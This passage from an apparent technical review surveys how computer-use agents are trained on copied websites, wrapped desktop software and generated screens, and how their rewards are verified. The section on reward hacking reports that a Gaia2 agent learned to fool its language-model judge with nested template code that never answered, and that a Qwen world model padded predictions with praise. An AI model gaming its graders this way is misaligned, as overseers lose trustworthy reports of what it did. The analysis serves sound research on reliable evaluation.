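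The training set includes office programs, image editors and other desktop software of the kinds that OSWorld tests. It does not include WebArena's sites, so the WebArena columns give a better idea of how much the mock sites help with unfamiliar ones, and the gains there are much smaller. The variety of applications also mattered, since going from 10 environments to 80 produced gains that Wang and colleagues could not get by adding trajectories alone.

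### What the builders leave out

Developers control everything in these copies, but the copies contain only what their builders thought to include. In InfiniteWeb, Zhang and colleagues deliberately test only the functions that their tasks need, because they expect faults elsewhere to have no effect on what the agent learns.

That is reasonable if the agent stays close to the expected path, but agents stray from it during training. If the basket button works and the wishlist button does nothing, the agent may learn that any button that responds is part of the solution. This would mislead it on a real site, where almost every button responds. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether agents learn this.

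A small catalogue causes a similar problem. If a search for laptops under $500 returns a single laptop, the agent can buy it without comparing anything. InfiniteWeb also adds products to make each task possible, so an agent trained there would rarely have to report that nothing matches the request.

WebHarbor measured some of these gaps in a pilot in which coding agents rebuilt 26 sites. Thirteen of the copies had visual faults, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow interactions, such as buttons that did nothing. The coding agents often missed these problems, but human reviewers spotted them easily.

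The team also compared the size of its finished sites with other released collections, including WebArena-Infinity, a set of 13 generated sites:

| Average per site | WebArena-Infinity | CUA-Gym | AutoWebWorld | WebHarbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 8.8 | 14.3 | 21.9 | 37.3 |
| Stored image files | 0 | 0.6 | 79.4 | 1,319.9 |
| Lines of code | 4,734 | 5,913 | 3,589 | 6,611 |

WebHarbor ranks first on every measure, but its own team chose the measures, and a site with many pages can still have many buttons that don't work. The counts are also open to dispute. Wu and colleagues report 875 pages in total for AutoWebWorld, or about 30 per site. The image count omits images loaded from other sites.

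The difference in images probably matters most. CUA-Gym's imitation of Amazon has photos of scenery instead of products, so an agent trained on it has no reason to look at the pictures and can't practise choosing a shoe by its appearance.

### Adding depth by hand

WebHarbor tries to close these gaps with human labour. Its 153 sites copy real ones, including Amazon, GitHub and YouTube. As in InfiniteWeb, the tasks determine what to build, but WebHarbor also extends each copy after building it. A coding agent explores the real site, builds a version with its own database, then attempts every task and adds any missing pages, forms or records.

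Another stage makes the tasks harder to solve by accident. Its instructions require an ordinary search to return at least six results, with no more than half fully matching the request. There must also be at least five near misses, such as a jacket of the right brand and price but the wrong size. If a task is meant to require opening a product page, the answer must not appear in the search results.

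Finally, human reviewers compare the copy with the original, carry out each task and report faults to the coding agent. Each site went through two or three rounds of one to two hours, which implies roughly 300 to 900 hours of reviewing for the whole collection. Over about five months, 57 volunteers produced 3,518 tasks, of which 32% require a login and 36% change stored data.

The copies still simplify a lot. They replace interactive maps and live price tickers with approximations or static pictures. The instructions for building a site specify four standard customers, each with a few orders and saved items, whereas a real account may have years of clutter.

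### Copies compared with live sites

WebHarbor tested its website copies by repeating an earlier experiment, OpenWebRL, which used reinforcement learning on 2,102 tasks across 704 live websites. The new run started from the same fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-4B and used the same algorithm and the same judge, GPT-4.1, but its 2,288 tasks ran on 123 of the copies.

| Reinforcement learning | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | WebArena |
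|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 47.0% | 26.1% |
| On live sites | 74.1% | 67.0% | 20.4% |
| On copies | 81.2% | 70.4% | 28.8% |

The agent trained on the copies led on all three benchmarks. The WebVoyager result is the most convincing because the team kept all 15 of that benchmark's sites out of training. All 123 training sites are copies of sites in Online-Mind2Web, so the agent had already practised on similar pages, though with different tasks. On WebArena, it completed six more tasks out of 226 than the starting model.

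The WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web scores in the first two rows come from the earlier paper, so the live sites may have changed between the tests. The team also trained only one model. Still, the result is good evidence that an agent can learn to use live websites without training on them.

The choice of tasks is a likelier explanation for the lead of the agent trained on copies than more reliable rewards. On WebHarbor's own test set, that agent's lead over the live-trained agent was largest, at 13.3 points, on tasks that require logging in. A verifier can make rewards more reliable by reading a copy's database, but the team used its verifiers only for monitoring and kept GPT-4.1 as the judge during training to match the earlier experiment.

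Copies may be easier than the originals. Four agents scored 4.4 to 18.8 points higher on WebHarbor's versions of the WebVoyager sites than on the live benchmark. *WebHarbor* attributes this to fewer outdated tasks and blocked pages, but simpler sites could also raise scores. The copies are also nearly too easy for the best models. GPT-6 Astra, using the same kind of mouse-and-keyboard interface, passed 86.7% of the test tasks according to the verifiers and 95.4% according to a judge.

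### Using the real program

Developers can often run actual desktop software in a virtual machine instead of copying it, and reset the machine after each attempt. *CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 16 programs, including LibreOffice, the 3D modelling program Blender and the mapping program QGIS. All of the programs' menus are present and work as they would for any user.

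A coding agent installs each program, fixes problems until it launches, and saves the setup so that others can reproduce it. It also downloads real documents and projects from public collections to use as seed states. The agents in training can use about 404 text commands as well as the mouse and keyboard, because some jobs, such as making the same change to a hundred objects, are very slow with the mouse and keyboard alone.

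Kimi-K2.5 then explores the programs, combines operations it has seen into tasks, and attempts them. It receives hints about which parts suit commands and which suit the mouse. An attempt costs about $0.26. In a test on 320 tasks, 51% of attempts scored high enough to keep, so a usable trajectory costs about $0.51. The full dataset has 4,923 trajectories.

Developers have less control over real applications than over purpose-built copies. A mock shop can record each step of a purchase in a convenient place, but Blender and QGIS store their results in different ways. Shi and colleagues use GPT-5.4 as a judge instead of writing a verifier for every task. It seems to judge well, since human reviewers agreed that 475 of 480 accepted runs were complete successes, perhaps because it can use command output and evidence from exported files as well as screenshots.

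The paper's summary reports a gain of 16.8 points on OSWorld for Qwen3.5-9B, but this compares the trained model with and without the text commands. The full results, on 244 of OSWorld's tasks, are less impressive for an agent that works only through the screen:

| Model | Screen only | Screen and commands |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.7% | 24.6% |
| The same model after training | 23.4% | 40.2% |

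Training added 1.7 points, or about four tasks, in screen-only use. The gain with commands is large, but most of it depends on training on the programs that OSWorld includes. When Shi and colleagues trained the model only on the eight programs that OSWorld doesn't include, it gained 3.2 points.

Wrapping real programs gives an agent realistic practice, but developers may have to wrap each program they want it to use well, and they need to be able to install it. Gmail and Amazon run on their owners' servers, so a developer who wants a practice version that can be reset has to build a copy or have a model predict the screens.

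## Can a generative model stand in for the software?

After a click, a program works out what to display by running code on everything it has stored. A world model skips the code and predicts the display. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-CC*, a benchmark for such models, write the difference as two equations. With real software,

(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) = E(sₜ, aₜ)

where E is the software, sₜ the full state of the machine, aₜ the action and oₜ₊₁ the next screen. With a world model,

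ôₜ₊₁ = W(Hₜ, aₜ)

where Hₜ contains the first screen and every action and predicted screen since then, and the hat marks a prediction. The state is missing from the second equation. Suppose an agent exports a spreadsheet to the Invoices folder, does something else for a while and then opens the folder. A real file manager lists the PDF because the file is on the disk. A world model has no disk, so it shows the PDF only if it infers from earlier screens that there should be one.

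In return, developers don't have to install anything, buy a licence or reset a virtual machine, and they can use the model to try to imitate software they don't own.

### Simulators that write text

Screens represented as text, such as accessibility trees, are the easiest to predict because language models have been trained on a lot of web code. *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (Wang, Yin et al., 2025) uses GPT-4o-mini as a simulator without further training. If the agent types "sneakers" into a shop's search box and presses Enter, the model first predicts an overview (a results page for sneakers), then drafts the page's contents in prose, and finally converts the draft into a tree with coordinates for every element. The tree covers the whole page, including the part below the visible area, so a fixed rule can handle scrolling without the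 model generating new content.

The teacher starts without an instruction. It proposes small goals along the way, such as opening the account page and then checking the order history, and stops when it judges that it has completed a coherent task. A model then describes the overall task and rewrites the teacher's thoughts to fit it.

On WebArena and AndroidWorld, agents trained on these runs matched or beat open-source agents trained on real interfaces. They also beat agents that Wang and colleagues trained with the same pipeline in the benchmarks' own environments. Variety is the likely reason, since WebArena has one shop and a simulator can produce a new one for every run. However, one version of the simulator does use the test environment, retrieving a few real transitions from it to imitate.

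Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *WebWorld*, train a simulator specifically for the job, in sizes from 8 to 32 billion parameters. The loss is the earlier fine-tuning formula with the roles swapped, so that the model learns to produce the next page given the action:

L(θ) = −E [ Σₜ log P_θ(oₜ₊₁ | I, Hₜ, aₜ) ]

The training data comes from the open web. Crawlers that clicked at random produced 293,000 short trajectories, agents that explored freely produced 38,000 longer ones, and agents given specific tasks produced 94,000 successful runs. The reported total of 1.06 million trajectories also includes runs converted to other page formats, reformatted public datasets and ordinary chat.

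They then had an agent work inside the simulator, kept 8,000 successful trajectories and trained student models on them. Qwen3-8B rose from 9.8% to 20.7% on WebArena and from 49.4% to 59.3% on MiniWob++, a set of miniature web tasks. Qwen3-14B rose from 15.1% to 24.3% on WebArena. The baselines are the same models before this training, so the results don't show how 8,000 simulated runs compare with 8,000 real ones.

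Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator is too optimistic and tends to show the agent's actions succeeding. If an agent submits a form with a required field empty, a real site shows an error, but the simulator may show a confirmation page. A pipeline that keeps only successful runs can therefore keep false successes, because the success is also simulated. Their data cleaning may be part of the cause. They removed every transition in which nothing visibly changed, because slow pages often cause these, so the model was trained on very few clicks that do nothing.

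*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes similar filtering. The team removed unchanged screens from its interface data because they would teach the model to copy the previous screen regardless of the action. It also excluded runs with network errors or checks that the visitor is human. Both filters make sense for learning what actions normally do, but they leave a simulator with few examples of how websites fail.

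This model covers seven kinds of environment, including three graphical ones (Android, the web and desktops) that it represents as text. The team started with more than 10 million recorded trajectories and trained the model in three stages. Continued pre-training taught it how environments respond, SFT on 7,094 examples taught it to reason before predicting, and RL on about 92,000 more improved its accuracy. During RL, a judge compared most predictions with the real response, and code checked some of them. The model learned to raise its score by adding praise to its predictions, such as saying an operation had "completed successfully with all fields correctly populated." The team countered this with the code-based checks and stricter judging.

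On the team's own benchmark, the larger model scored 58.7 out of 100, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. On the three graphical environments, it averaged 59.7 and came fifth, behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 61.1. None of these models comes close to reliably reproducing the real response.

Even so, training in a simulation can work better than training in the real environment. The team trained one search agent against a live search engine and another against a simulated one, for 60 steps each. The agents had to collect facts from the web into a table, and were scored on how many required cells they found and how many of their entries were right. The starting model scored 34.0%, the agent trained on the live engine 45.6%, and the agent trained in simulation 50.3%.

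The agents worked through text tools, so this isn't direct evidence about clicking through an interface. The simulated engine was also deliberately harder to use. Its results came from invented worlds, such as a 2029 ranking of smartphones that don't exist, so the agent couldn't answer from memory. The simulator was also instructed to leave full answers out of the search snippets. In response, the agent went from 2.5 to 4.0 page extractions per run, while the agent on the live engine dropped to 1.5. The advantage may therefore come mostly from the better training exercise, and a real search engine with shortened snippets might have produced a similar gain.

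Simulation without such instructions lowered the agent's score on Tool Decathlon, a benchmark of multi-step tasks across 32 applications, from 32.4% to 31.5%. With instructions to add errors and withhold intermediate results, the score rose to 36.1%.

### Drawing a desktop that doesn't exist

A text simulator can't teach an agent to recognise an unlabelled icon. Some world models write web code and render it as a screenshot, which keeps text sharp but loses photographs and custom icons. *AutoGUIWorld*, which Tencent's Hunyuan AI Data Team published in October 2026, uses OpenAI's image generator gpt-image-2 to draw the screens. Its pipeline has six stages:

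1. **Sample a scene.** The pipeline chooses an operating system, a visual style and a set of open windows. A language model expands these choices into a detailed description, and the image generator draws the first screenshot.
2. **Write a task.** A model receives a list of what is visible and writes a task that uses only those elements. Writing the task after the scene avoids requests for files that aren't there.
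3. **Plan every action.** A planner writes the full sequence of actions, with the screen it expects before and after each one. The generator has drawn only the first screen at this point.
4. **Draw the next screen.** A model called Voyager looks at the current screenshot and the next planned action. It writes a thought, a one-sentence summary of the action and a description of the result. The image generator edits the current screenshot to match the description and has instructions to leave everything else unchanged.
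5. **Label the click.** LocateAnything, a grounding model, finds the region that fits a description such as "the Filters menu," and the centre of that region becomes the recorded click.
6. **Check the step.** A Gemini model inspects the screens before and after the action, along with the marked target.

As in *TongUI*, no program carries out the clicks, so a misplaced click label causes no visible error. The next screen follows the plan, so the right menu opens wherever the label is. Only the Gemini check protects against bad labels, and it led the team to move 3,390 of them.

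The prompts also allow for impossible tasks. In one, the agent has to switch GIMP to a "Blue" theme that doesn't exist. It should open the list of themes, find that blue isn't there and report failure, and a special field forbids the generator from drawing a blue option. This is a sensible answer to the invented-file problem, but the released data contains almost no failed endings (none on Ubuntu, 0.29% on Windows and 0.68% on macOS). Either few of these tasks made it into the data, or the team counts a correct refusal as a success.

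The finished dataset has 79,266 single-step samples, with 35,209 from Chrome, 24,250 from Ubuntu, 14,778 from Windows and 5,029 from macOS. They cover 67 websites and dozens of desktop programs, including engineering, audio and scientific software that would be tedious or expensive to install.

### Better on scientific software, worse in the browser

The team trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on this data and tested it on software that really runs, plus one grounding test:

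| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 33.0% | 40.8% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 19.4% | 27.9% |
| macOSWorld | 28.1% | 45.0% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 14.0% | 32.2% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro (grounding only) | 31.7% | 57.1% |
| Chrome tasks in OSWorld | 39.0% | 26.0% |
| Chrome tasks in Windows Agent Arena | 11.2% | 0.0% |

The overall gains are large for data made without running software, and they appear on all three desktop systems. The same base model did worse on all four interactive benchmarks when trained on AgentNet's human recordings, although the two runs used different inference settings. On ScienceBoard, the number of completed tasks rose from 20 to 46 out of 143. Half of the increase came from KAlgebra, a graphing calculator, where the model went from 2 of 31 tasks to 15.

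The CUA-Gym project measured the same base model at 54.5% on OSWorld-Verified, far above the 33.0% here and above the trained model's 40.8%. The two projects used different set-ups, and this one had the model act without a separate reasoning stage, so some of the improvement may come from learning to work in this format. Learning the format wouldn't easily explain why KAlgebra improved so much more than the other scientific programs, but it makes the overall gain hard to compare with those from other pipelines.

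The Chrome results are odd because Chrome supplied 44% of the training samples, more than any other environment. The team doesn't explain them, but one possibility is that the Chrome data is poorer. The team audited transitions only on the desktop systems, so there is no published error rate for the Chrome data. It also inferred how many Chrome samples each filtering stage received by assuming the same retention rates as on desktops.

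The samples may also be clean but unrealistic. The planner has to predict what a web page will look like after a link opens, and the prompts forbid cookie banners, consent dialogs and newsletter pop-ups. To complete a task about a particular Chrome setting, the agent has to go to that setting's real location. An agent trained on several plausible but wrong settings pages might do worse than one trained on no settings pages at all.

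### Errors from one screen to the next

The desktop audit covered 42,526 transitions. The Gemini model found that the next screen was inconsistent with the action in 1,293 of them, or 3.04%. Some of these had bad inputs, such as a target that wasn't on the screen. After the team removed those cases, 818 of the remaining 39,351 transitions were inconsistent, or 2.08%. The rate depended heavily on the action:

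| Action | Inconsistent transitions, bad inputs removed |
|---|---|
| Drag | 7.58% |
| Scroll | 7.09% |
| Text entry | 6.35% |
| Keyboard shortcut | 3.23% |
| Single key press | 2.16% |
| Click | 0.67% |

A click usually opens or highlights something, and many different results would look reasonable, while text entry has exactly one correct result. The team reports no human check of the Gemini model's verdicts in this audit, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

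The team describes four types of failure:

- **Substituted text.** The agent types one terminal command, and a different but plausible one appears on the screen.
- **Finishing too early.** The agent types the wording of a flyer, and the next screen already shows the finished flyer with its fonts and colours, even though the formatting steps haven't happened yet.
- **Missing effects.** A drag or scroll leaves the screen as it was, or a click fails to change a switch.
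- **Altered content.** In the programming tool Xcode, a shortcut that should only move the cursor also deletes and rearranges code.

The student learns to predict actions, not screens, so a bad screen does harm as the input for the next step. Suppose the plan is to type a command and then press Enter. If the wrong command appears on the screen, the planned action is still to press Enter, and the student learns to run commands without reading them. If the screen shows the flyer finished too early, the student learns to apply formatting that is already there. If a scroll has no effect, the student learns to click as though the page had moved.

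The filter may also remove the wrong sample. When the wrong command appears after typing, the sample for the typing step is still fine, because it pairs the screen before typing with the correct action. The damaged screen is in the next sample, for pressing Enter. As the team describes it, the filter drops the step whose transition failed, which here is the typing step. It can keep the next step if that step's action is still possible on the damaged screen, and pressing Enter nearly always is. Discarding everything after a failed transition would be safer but would lose a lot of data.

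Small error rates also add up over a run. If each transition has a 2.08% chance of being inconsistent and errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 12 steps is

1 − (1 − 0.0208)¹² ≈ 0.22

so about 22% of 12-step runs would contain an error before filtering. Twelve steps is roughly the average for the Ubuntu runs. For a 24-step run, which is longer than about nine in ten of them, the figure is 40%. A run of 12 clicks would have only an 8% chance.

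Errors are unlikely to be independent, since the team found text failures especially common in terminal work on Ubuntu. Such clustering would lower the share of affected runs but put several errors in each affected run. But the calculation also leaves out mistakes that a comparison of neighbouring screens can't detect. For example, if a browser covers a document at step 3 and the document reappears at step 9 with different paragraphs, the judge can't detect the change because the previous screen doesn't show the document.

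The trajectories also run unusually smoothly. The planner has rules for clearing lock screens, permission prompts and dialogs before starting a task, but no trajectory in the release contains one of these blockers. Almost every run ends in success. Because the planner chose the actions in advance, the agent never has to revise the plan because of something on the screen.

### Keeping the story straight

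This kind of error breaks what Fu and colleagues call *contextual consistency*. A run is consistent if some plausible sequence of hidden states could have produced all its screens and allowed each action when it was taken. They illustrate four ways generated phone screens violate this: the app changes into a different one, an action takes effect a step late, a saved change disappears from later screens, or the home screen comes back without the app the agent needs.

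The main test begins with a real screenshot from one of 500 recorded phone trajectories. The world model then predicts each following screen from its own previous output, while a script supplies the recorded actions. The generator behind *AutoGUIWorld* scored 99.9 out of 100 for producing readable, usable screens and 65.9 for showing the effect of the action. It scored 16.7 on task progress, which reflects whether the recorded actions can still be carried out, and no other model did better. Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote each screen as web code, had the best overall score but got 16.4 for progress.

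The task-progress scores exaggerate the problem for training data. To score well, the world model has to predict what a specific real app contains, which one screenshot often doesn't show. If it invents a reasonable settings page with the button in a different place, a recorded tap on the original button may fail even though the invented app makes sense. A data pipeline avoids this problem because its planner chooses the next action first, and the generator can then draw a screen where that action works. The scores are more worrying for reinforcement learning, where the agent chooses its own actions and the world model has to respond sensibly to all of them.

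Access to earlier screens helps. Claude Opus 4.7's main consistency score rose from 46.9 to 65.0 when it received the history as well as the current screen and the action. Its task-progress score rose only from 13.1 to 16.4, so lack of memory is only part of the problem.

In *Imagine to Act*, Ning, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained an image editor on phone interfaces. They took pairs of consecutive screenshots from AndroidControl and had a vision-language model describe each change, listing which elements appeared, which disappeared and which would matter for the next action. The editor learned to produce the second screenshot from the first plus this description. Without the lists of added and removed elements, its accuracy score fell from 68.1 to 21.6. Most of the information about what apps do evidently comes from the written description rather than from the editor.

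To create new trajectories, a language model designs a task and describes each screen, and the editor draws the screens one after another. The average quality score given by a judge fell from 70.7 after one step to 64.2 after five and 48.8 after ten. Before its specialised training, the same editor's score fell from 64.0 to 29.6, so the training slows the decline but doesn't stop it. A filter discards any step where another model is less than 90% confident about the intended next action.

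Three sizes of Qwen3-VL improved on AndroidWorld after training only on synthetic screens made from public screenshots. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 39.4% to 43.8% on AndroidWorld and from 8.8% to 15.2% on MobileWorld. But grounding, the ability to locate targets on the screen, mostly got worse. The 4-billion-parameter model's grounding accuracy on the harder part of a recorded test fell from 77.0% to 64.7%, with the largest drop on small targets. Ning and colleagues suggest that real phones hide part of this problem, because buttons respond to taps slightly outside their edges and an agent can see when it has missed.

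They also mixed the synthetic data with real trajectories to train the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Training data | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|
| None | 30.2% |
| Synthetic only | 39.4% |
| Real only | 42.7% |
| Real, plus imagined trajectories | 44.8% |
| Real, plus restyled single screenshots | 47.4% |
| Real, plus both | 48.3% |

The restyled screenshots keep the same layout and text but change the colours and themes, so making them doesn't require a world model to predict what an action does. Adding them to the real data raised the score by 4.7 points, while adding imagined trajectories instead raised it by 2.2. Using both raised the score 0.9 points further than restyled screenshots alone, which is about one task if the benchmark has 116 tasks, as the percentages suggest. Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore seems to come from variety in appearance.

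On the hardest tasks, the full mixture scored 10.5% and real data alone scored 13.2%. Ning and colleagues attribute the gap to the decline in screen quality over long runs. This is plausible, but the published figures are consistent with a group of 19 hard tasks, in which case the difference is about half a task.

### What an agent can learn from flawed screens

Training on a screen with a made-up menu can still help, because the screen's flaws matter only if they would change what the agent should do. If the generator puts a photo editor's Filters menu where no real version has it, the correct response to "click the Filters menu" is still to click the menu where it appears in that picture.

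This makes grounding the easiest skill to teach with generated screens, provided the labels are accurate. The Hunyuan team tested how realistic the small details are by giving a classifier matched patches from real and generated desktops. On Ubuntu and Windows, it did little better than chance at identifying generated patches of text and icon edges. A classifier given whole screenshots could almost always identify the generated ones, but it could also nearly always tell two real datasets apart. An agent that learns to read labels and icons from these screens is therefore training on fairly realistic material. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the trained model's accuracy rose from 41.2% to 72.0% for text and from 16.2% to 32.9% for icons.

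Badly drawn screens can also teach the general order of a task. An agent needs to select data before charting it, whatever the spreadsheet looks like. The planner supplies this knowledge and the image generator illustrates it, much as the written descriptions accounted for most of the benefit in *Imagine to Act*. The student then understands a workflow about as well as the planner does. That could be enough for KAlgebra, if the planner already knew how to use a graphing calculator and the student mainly lacked practice in turning such knowledge into clicks.

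Screens drawn by an image model are much worse at teaching where things are in a specific program. A student model can learn that a setting is three menus deep only if the generator puts it there every time, and a generator that has only partly learned the program's layout will put it in several places. Drawn screens also can't teach the exact results of actions. If the agent runs a calculation, the image model draws a plausible number instead of computing the answer. Shortcuts that should only move the cursor sometimes change the code in these screens, and a student trained to predict the effects of actions from them would learn that error.

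Checking and recovery are missing because every planned click in *AutoGUIWorld* is supposed to work, so the student gets no practice at spotting a missed click. In the rare cases where the next screen shows the wrong result, the plan continues unchanged. Developers could script mistakes and repairs into the plan, much as Yang and colleagues did for Ferret-UI Lite, but they would also have to guess how the software would respond.

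Hidden state is the hardest limit to get around. There are no real files to inspect, so a judge has to rely on the generated screenshots. A world model that tends to show actions succeeding would display a convincing "Saved" message even if the agent hadn't filled in the filename. Reinforcement learning would then reward the agent for steps that would fail on a real computer.

The Hunyuan team suggests training image generators on interactions from particular programs, so that they learn the programs' actual rules. This would probably help with layouts and the common consequences of actions. But it requires recordings of the programs in use, so someone would still have to install and run the software.

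## How can an agent earn reward without completing the task?

Training on real software has a milder version of the problem with the world model's false "Saved" message, because a training program can't measure success directly. Let S be 1 if an attempt did what the user wanted and 0 if it didn't. Training uses only R, the score that a verifier or a judge gives the attempt.

An attempt with R = 1 and S = 0 is a false pass. Many false passes are accidents. But reinforcement learning makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely, so the agent will increasingly repeat any behaviour that reliably produces false passes. This is called reward hacking, and it doesn't require any intention to cheat.

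Researchers call rewards "verifiable" when they come from observable evidence, such as a changed web address. Hu and colleagues do not assume that such rewards are complete or impossible to game.

### How code and judges go wrong

A verifier checks only the conditions that somebody wrote down. Suppose the task is to put a blue mug in a shopping basket, and the verifier checks that the basket contains a blue mug. An agent that adds every mug in the shop will pass. So will an agent that adds the right mug but also changes the customer's delivery address, because the verifier doesn't check the address. The developer could require everything else to stay the same, but ordinary browsing changes many kinds of records, so such a strict rule would fail good attempts.

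Test scripts can already be too strict. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used human evaluation to correct the results of OSWorld-Verified's scripts. The scripts passed about 202 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 361 runs, while the paper's percentages imply that human evaluators passed about 237. The scripts therefore rejected at least 35 or so successful runs. In reinforcement learning, these errors would discourage valid ways of doing a task.

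Some training scores single clicks instead of whole tasks, and rewards any click that lands inside a box around the right element. This is a reasonable way to teach grounding, but a click on "Submit" earns the full reward even if the form is half empty. If the box is larger than the button, the agent can also earn reward for clicks that miss the button.

A judge can accept solutions that nobody anticipated, but it has to work from the recording. If the task was to turn off a setting and the last screenshots don't show that setting, the judge may have little evidence except the agent's claim that it did so. ZeroGUI, a 2025 training system, therefore shows its judge the screenshots without the agent's text. Cui and colleagues tested this choice with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. Adding the agent's actions and text lowered the judge's accuracy from 86.7% to 85.3% on runs by UI-TARS-1.5-7B,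 but raised it from 83.7% to 84.7% on runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. These differences are only about five and four runs, so they're weak evidence, but it makes sense that a less reliable agent's commentary would be more misleading.

ZeroGUI also asks its judge for several verdicts and takes the majority. If a judge passes 5% of failed attempts and its errors are independent, a majority of three verdicts passes only 0.7% of them. But the errors often aren't independent. If the screenshots don't show the setting, all three verdicts lack the same evidence.

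### Why hard tasks make judge errors worse

Suppose a judge passes 90% of successful attempts and 5% of failed ones. That sounds like a good judge. How much its errors matter depends on how often the agent succeeds, as these figures for 1,000 attempts show:

| | Agent succeeds 10% of the time | Agent succeeds 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Successes the judge accepts | 90 | 450 |
| Failures the judge accepts | 45 | 25 |
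| Failures as a share of accepted attempts | 33% | 5% |

In general, if p is the agent's success rate, t the share of successes that the judge passes and f the share of failures that it passes, then

share of accepted attempts that failed = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + tp]

A developer who uses this judge to filter demonstrations from the weaker agent will get a dataset in which a third of the runs failed the task.

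According to Cui and colleagues, 13% of the runs that ZeroGUI's judging method accepted from Claude Sonnet 4.5 were failures, compared with 23% of those it accepted from UI-TARS, a much weaker agent. Yet the published percentages imply that the judge passed only about 10% of UI-TARS's failures, compared with about 25% of Claude's. A capable agent's failures are probably more convincing. The judge was also Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it may have misread the same screens in the same way as the agent.

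Reinforcement learning can magnify a single error, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each attempt's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Take eight attempts at a hard task, all of which really failed, and suppose the judge passes one by mistake. The mean is 1/8 = 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.33. The false pass gets

(1 − 0.125) / 0.33 ≈ +2.65

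and each of the other seven gets about −0.38. Training then strongly favours whatever the agent did in the attempt that fooled the judge. On an easier task with four real successes, one false pass and three failures, the false pass gets only +0.77, and it shares the credit with four attempts that deserved it.

If the judge had correctly failed all eight attempts, every score would have been equal and the agent would have learned nothing from the task. So on tasks the agent cannot yet complete, it learns only from the judge's errors. With a false-pass rate of 5%, about 34% of groups of eight failed attempts would contain at least one false pass.

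Random grading errors do less harm than one might expect because they push the agent in different directions from one group to the next and partly cancel out. Errors with a common cause are more dangerous. For example, if a confident closing message slightly raises the chance of a pass on every task, the resulting false passes all push the agent in the same direction.

### An agent that learned to confuse its judge

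*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes training experiments at Meta in which an agent earned reward without completing the task. The environment imitates a smartphone with 12 apps, including email, messages and a calendar. The agent operates the apps through text commands, so it never sees a screen.

The verifier checks every action that changes something against a reference solution written by a person. It uses code to check exact details, such as which email the agent replied to. For free text, such as the wording of a message, it uses a language model to judge whether the text is equivalent to the reference.

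In the search tasks, the only such action is the final answer to the user, so the reward depends almost entirely on how the language model judges that one message. The agent learned to fill the message with increasingly complicated code. In one example, it had to name the person with whom the user had the most calendar events. The language model accepted a message that began by promising the answer, then continued with long, nested template conditions that never named anyone.

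The fix was to ask the language model another question, the same one for every task, about the style of the message rather than its content. In follow-up experiments, this stopped the exploit and prevented further hacking. It worked because the nonsense looked nothing like a normal reply. Short, fluent, wrong answers would presumably pass a style check, so the main check still has to catch them.

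Froger and colleagues also compared verdicts with human labels on 450 trajectories:

| Method | Agreement with people | Accepted attempts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone, given all the criteria | 72% | 53% |
| Combined verifier | 98% | 99% |

Splitting the decision into small checks and using code wherever possible clearly helps. But these trajectories came from running various models on the benchmark, whereas the agent that exploited the verifier had trained against it. A verifier can be 99% precise on ordinary attempts and much less precise on attempts by an agent that has had thousands of chances to find the verifier's weak points. The team also tested whether the verifier detected changes they had made to correct solutions but, as they point out, such tests catch only the behaviour that developers anticipate.

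The language model in this case read text, but many screen-based judges also read the agent's messages, and some read documents the agent wrote. Alibaba's Qwen Team saw something similar when its world model raised its score by adding praise to its own predictions.

### Going back to look for evidence

If the recording leaves out the decisive evidence, a judge can inspect the machine after the agent has finished. Cui and colleagues built a verifier called VAGEN that does this in stages, starting with the cheapest:

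1. It looks at the final screenshot and a summary of what the agent did. The summary leaves out the agent's plans and opinions.
2. If that isn't enough, it looks back at particular screenshots from the run.
3. If it still can't decide, it runs commands or uses the mouse and keyboard to examine files and settings on the machine.

Checking that a task was completed is often easier than completing it. A verifier can confirm that an agent bought a book by opening the list of orders, whereas the agent had to search, choose and pay. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the verifier, VAGEN agreed with human assessments on 92.9% of Claude's OSWorld runs and 93.4% of UI-TARS's, about nine and seven points higher than ZeroGUI's method. When VAGEN was measured against the test scripts instead, its score fell by four to six points without access to the machine.

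Training on better verdicts also improved the agent more. The team trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B with GRPO on 6,000 tasks from *AgentSynth*, with 16 attempts per task. Its OSWorld-Verified score rose from 22.4% to 34.3% when VAGEN supplied the reward, and to 30.5% with the best alternative.

Running a large model as an investigator after every attempt takes a lot of compute. *VeriCUA* instead trains a small model, called the judge, to do the job. The judge lists conditions for success and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If any condition is violated, the judge marks the attempt as a failure. If none are violated but some are unresolved, a separate agent called the probe looks for evidence on the live machine, at most twice.

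Finding the right place to check is the difficult part. In one test, the agent had to disable the Presenter Console in a slide program. A judge without the special training gave the probe only the condition to verify, and the probe spent nine steps without finding the setting. The trained judge also gave it the menu path, Tools and then Options, and the probe took two steps.

The team first trained the judge to imitate successful investigations by Kimi-K2.6. It then used reinforcement learning, with the benchmark's own scripts providing the correct answers. A correct verdict gets a higher reward if the judge reached it without the probe, and a wrong verdict gets a larger penalty if the judge didn't check. The team couldn't use standard GRPO, which needs several attempts from the same starting point, because the judge starts from whatever state the agent left the machine in. That state may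 be impossible to reproduce, and the probe can change it. The judge therefore gets one attempt per state, and training compares its score with those from other tasks in the batch.

These are the rates of agreement with the benchmarks' scripts:

| Method | OSWorld | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI's screenshot judge, 4B model | 71.5% | 73.0% | 51.0% |
| Judge and probe, untrained 4B judge | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% |
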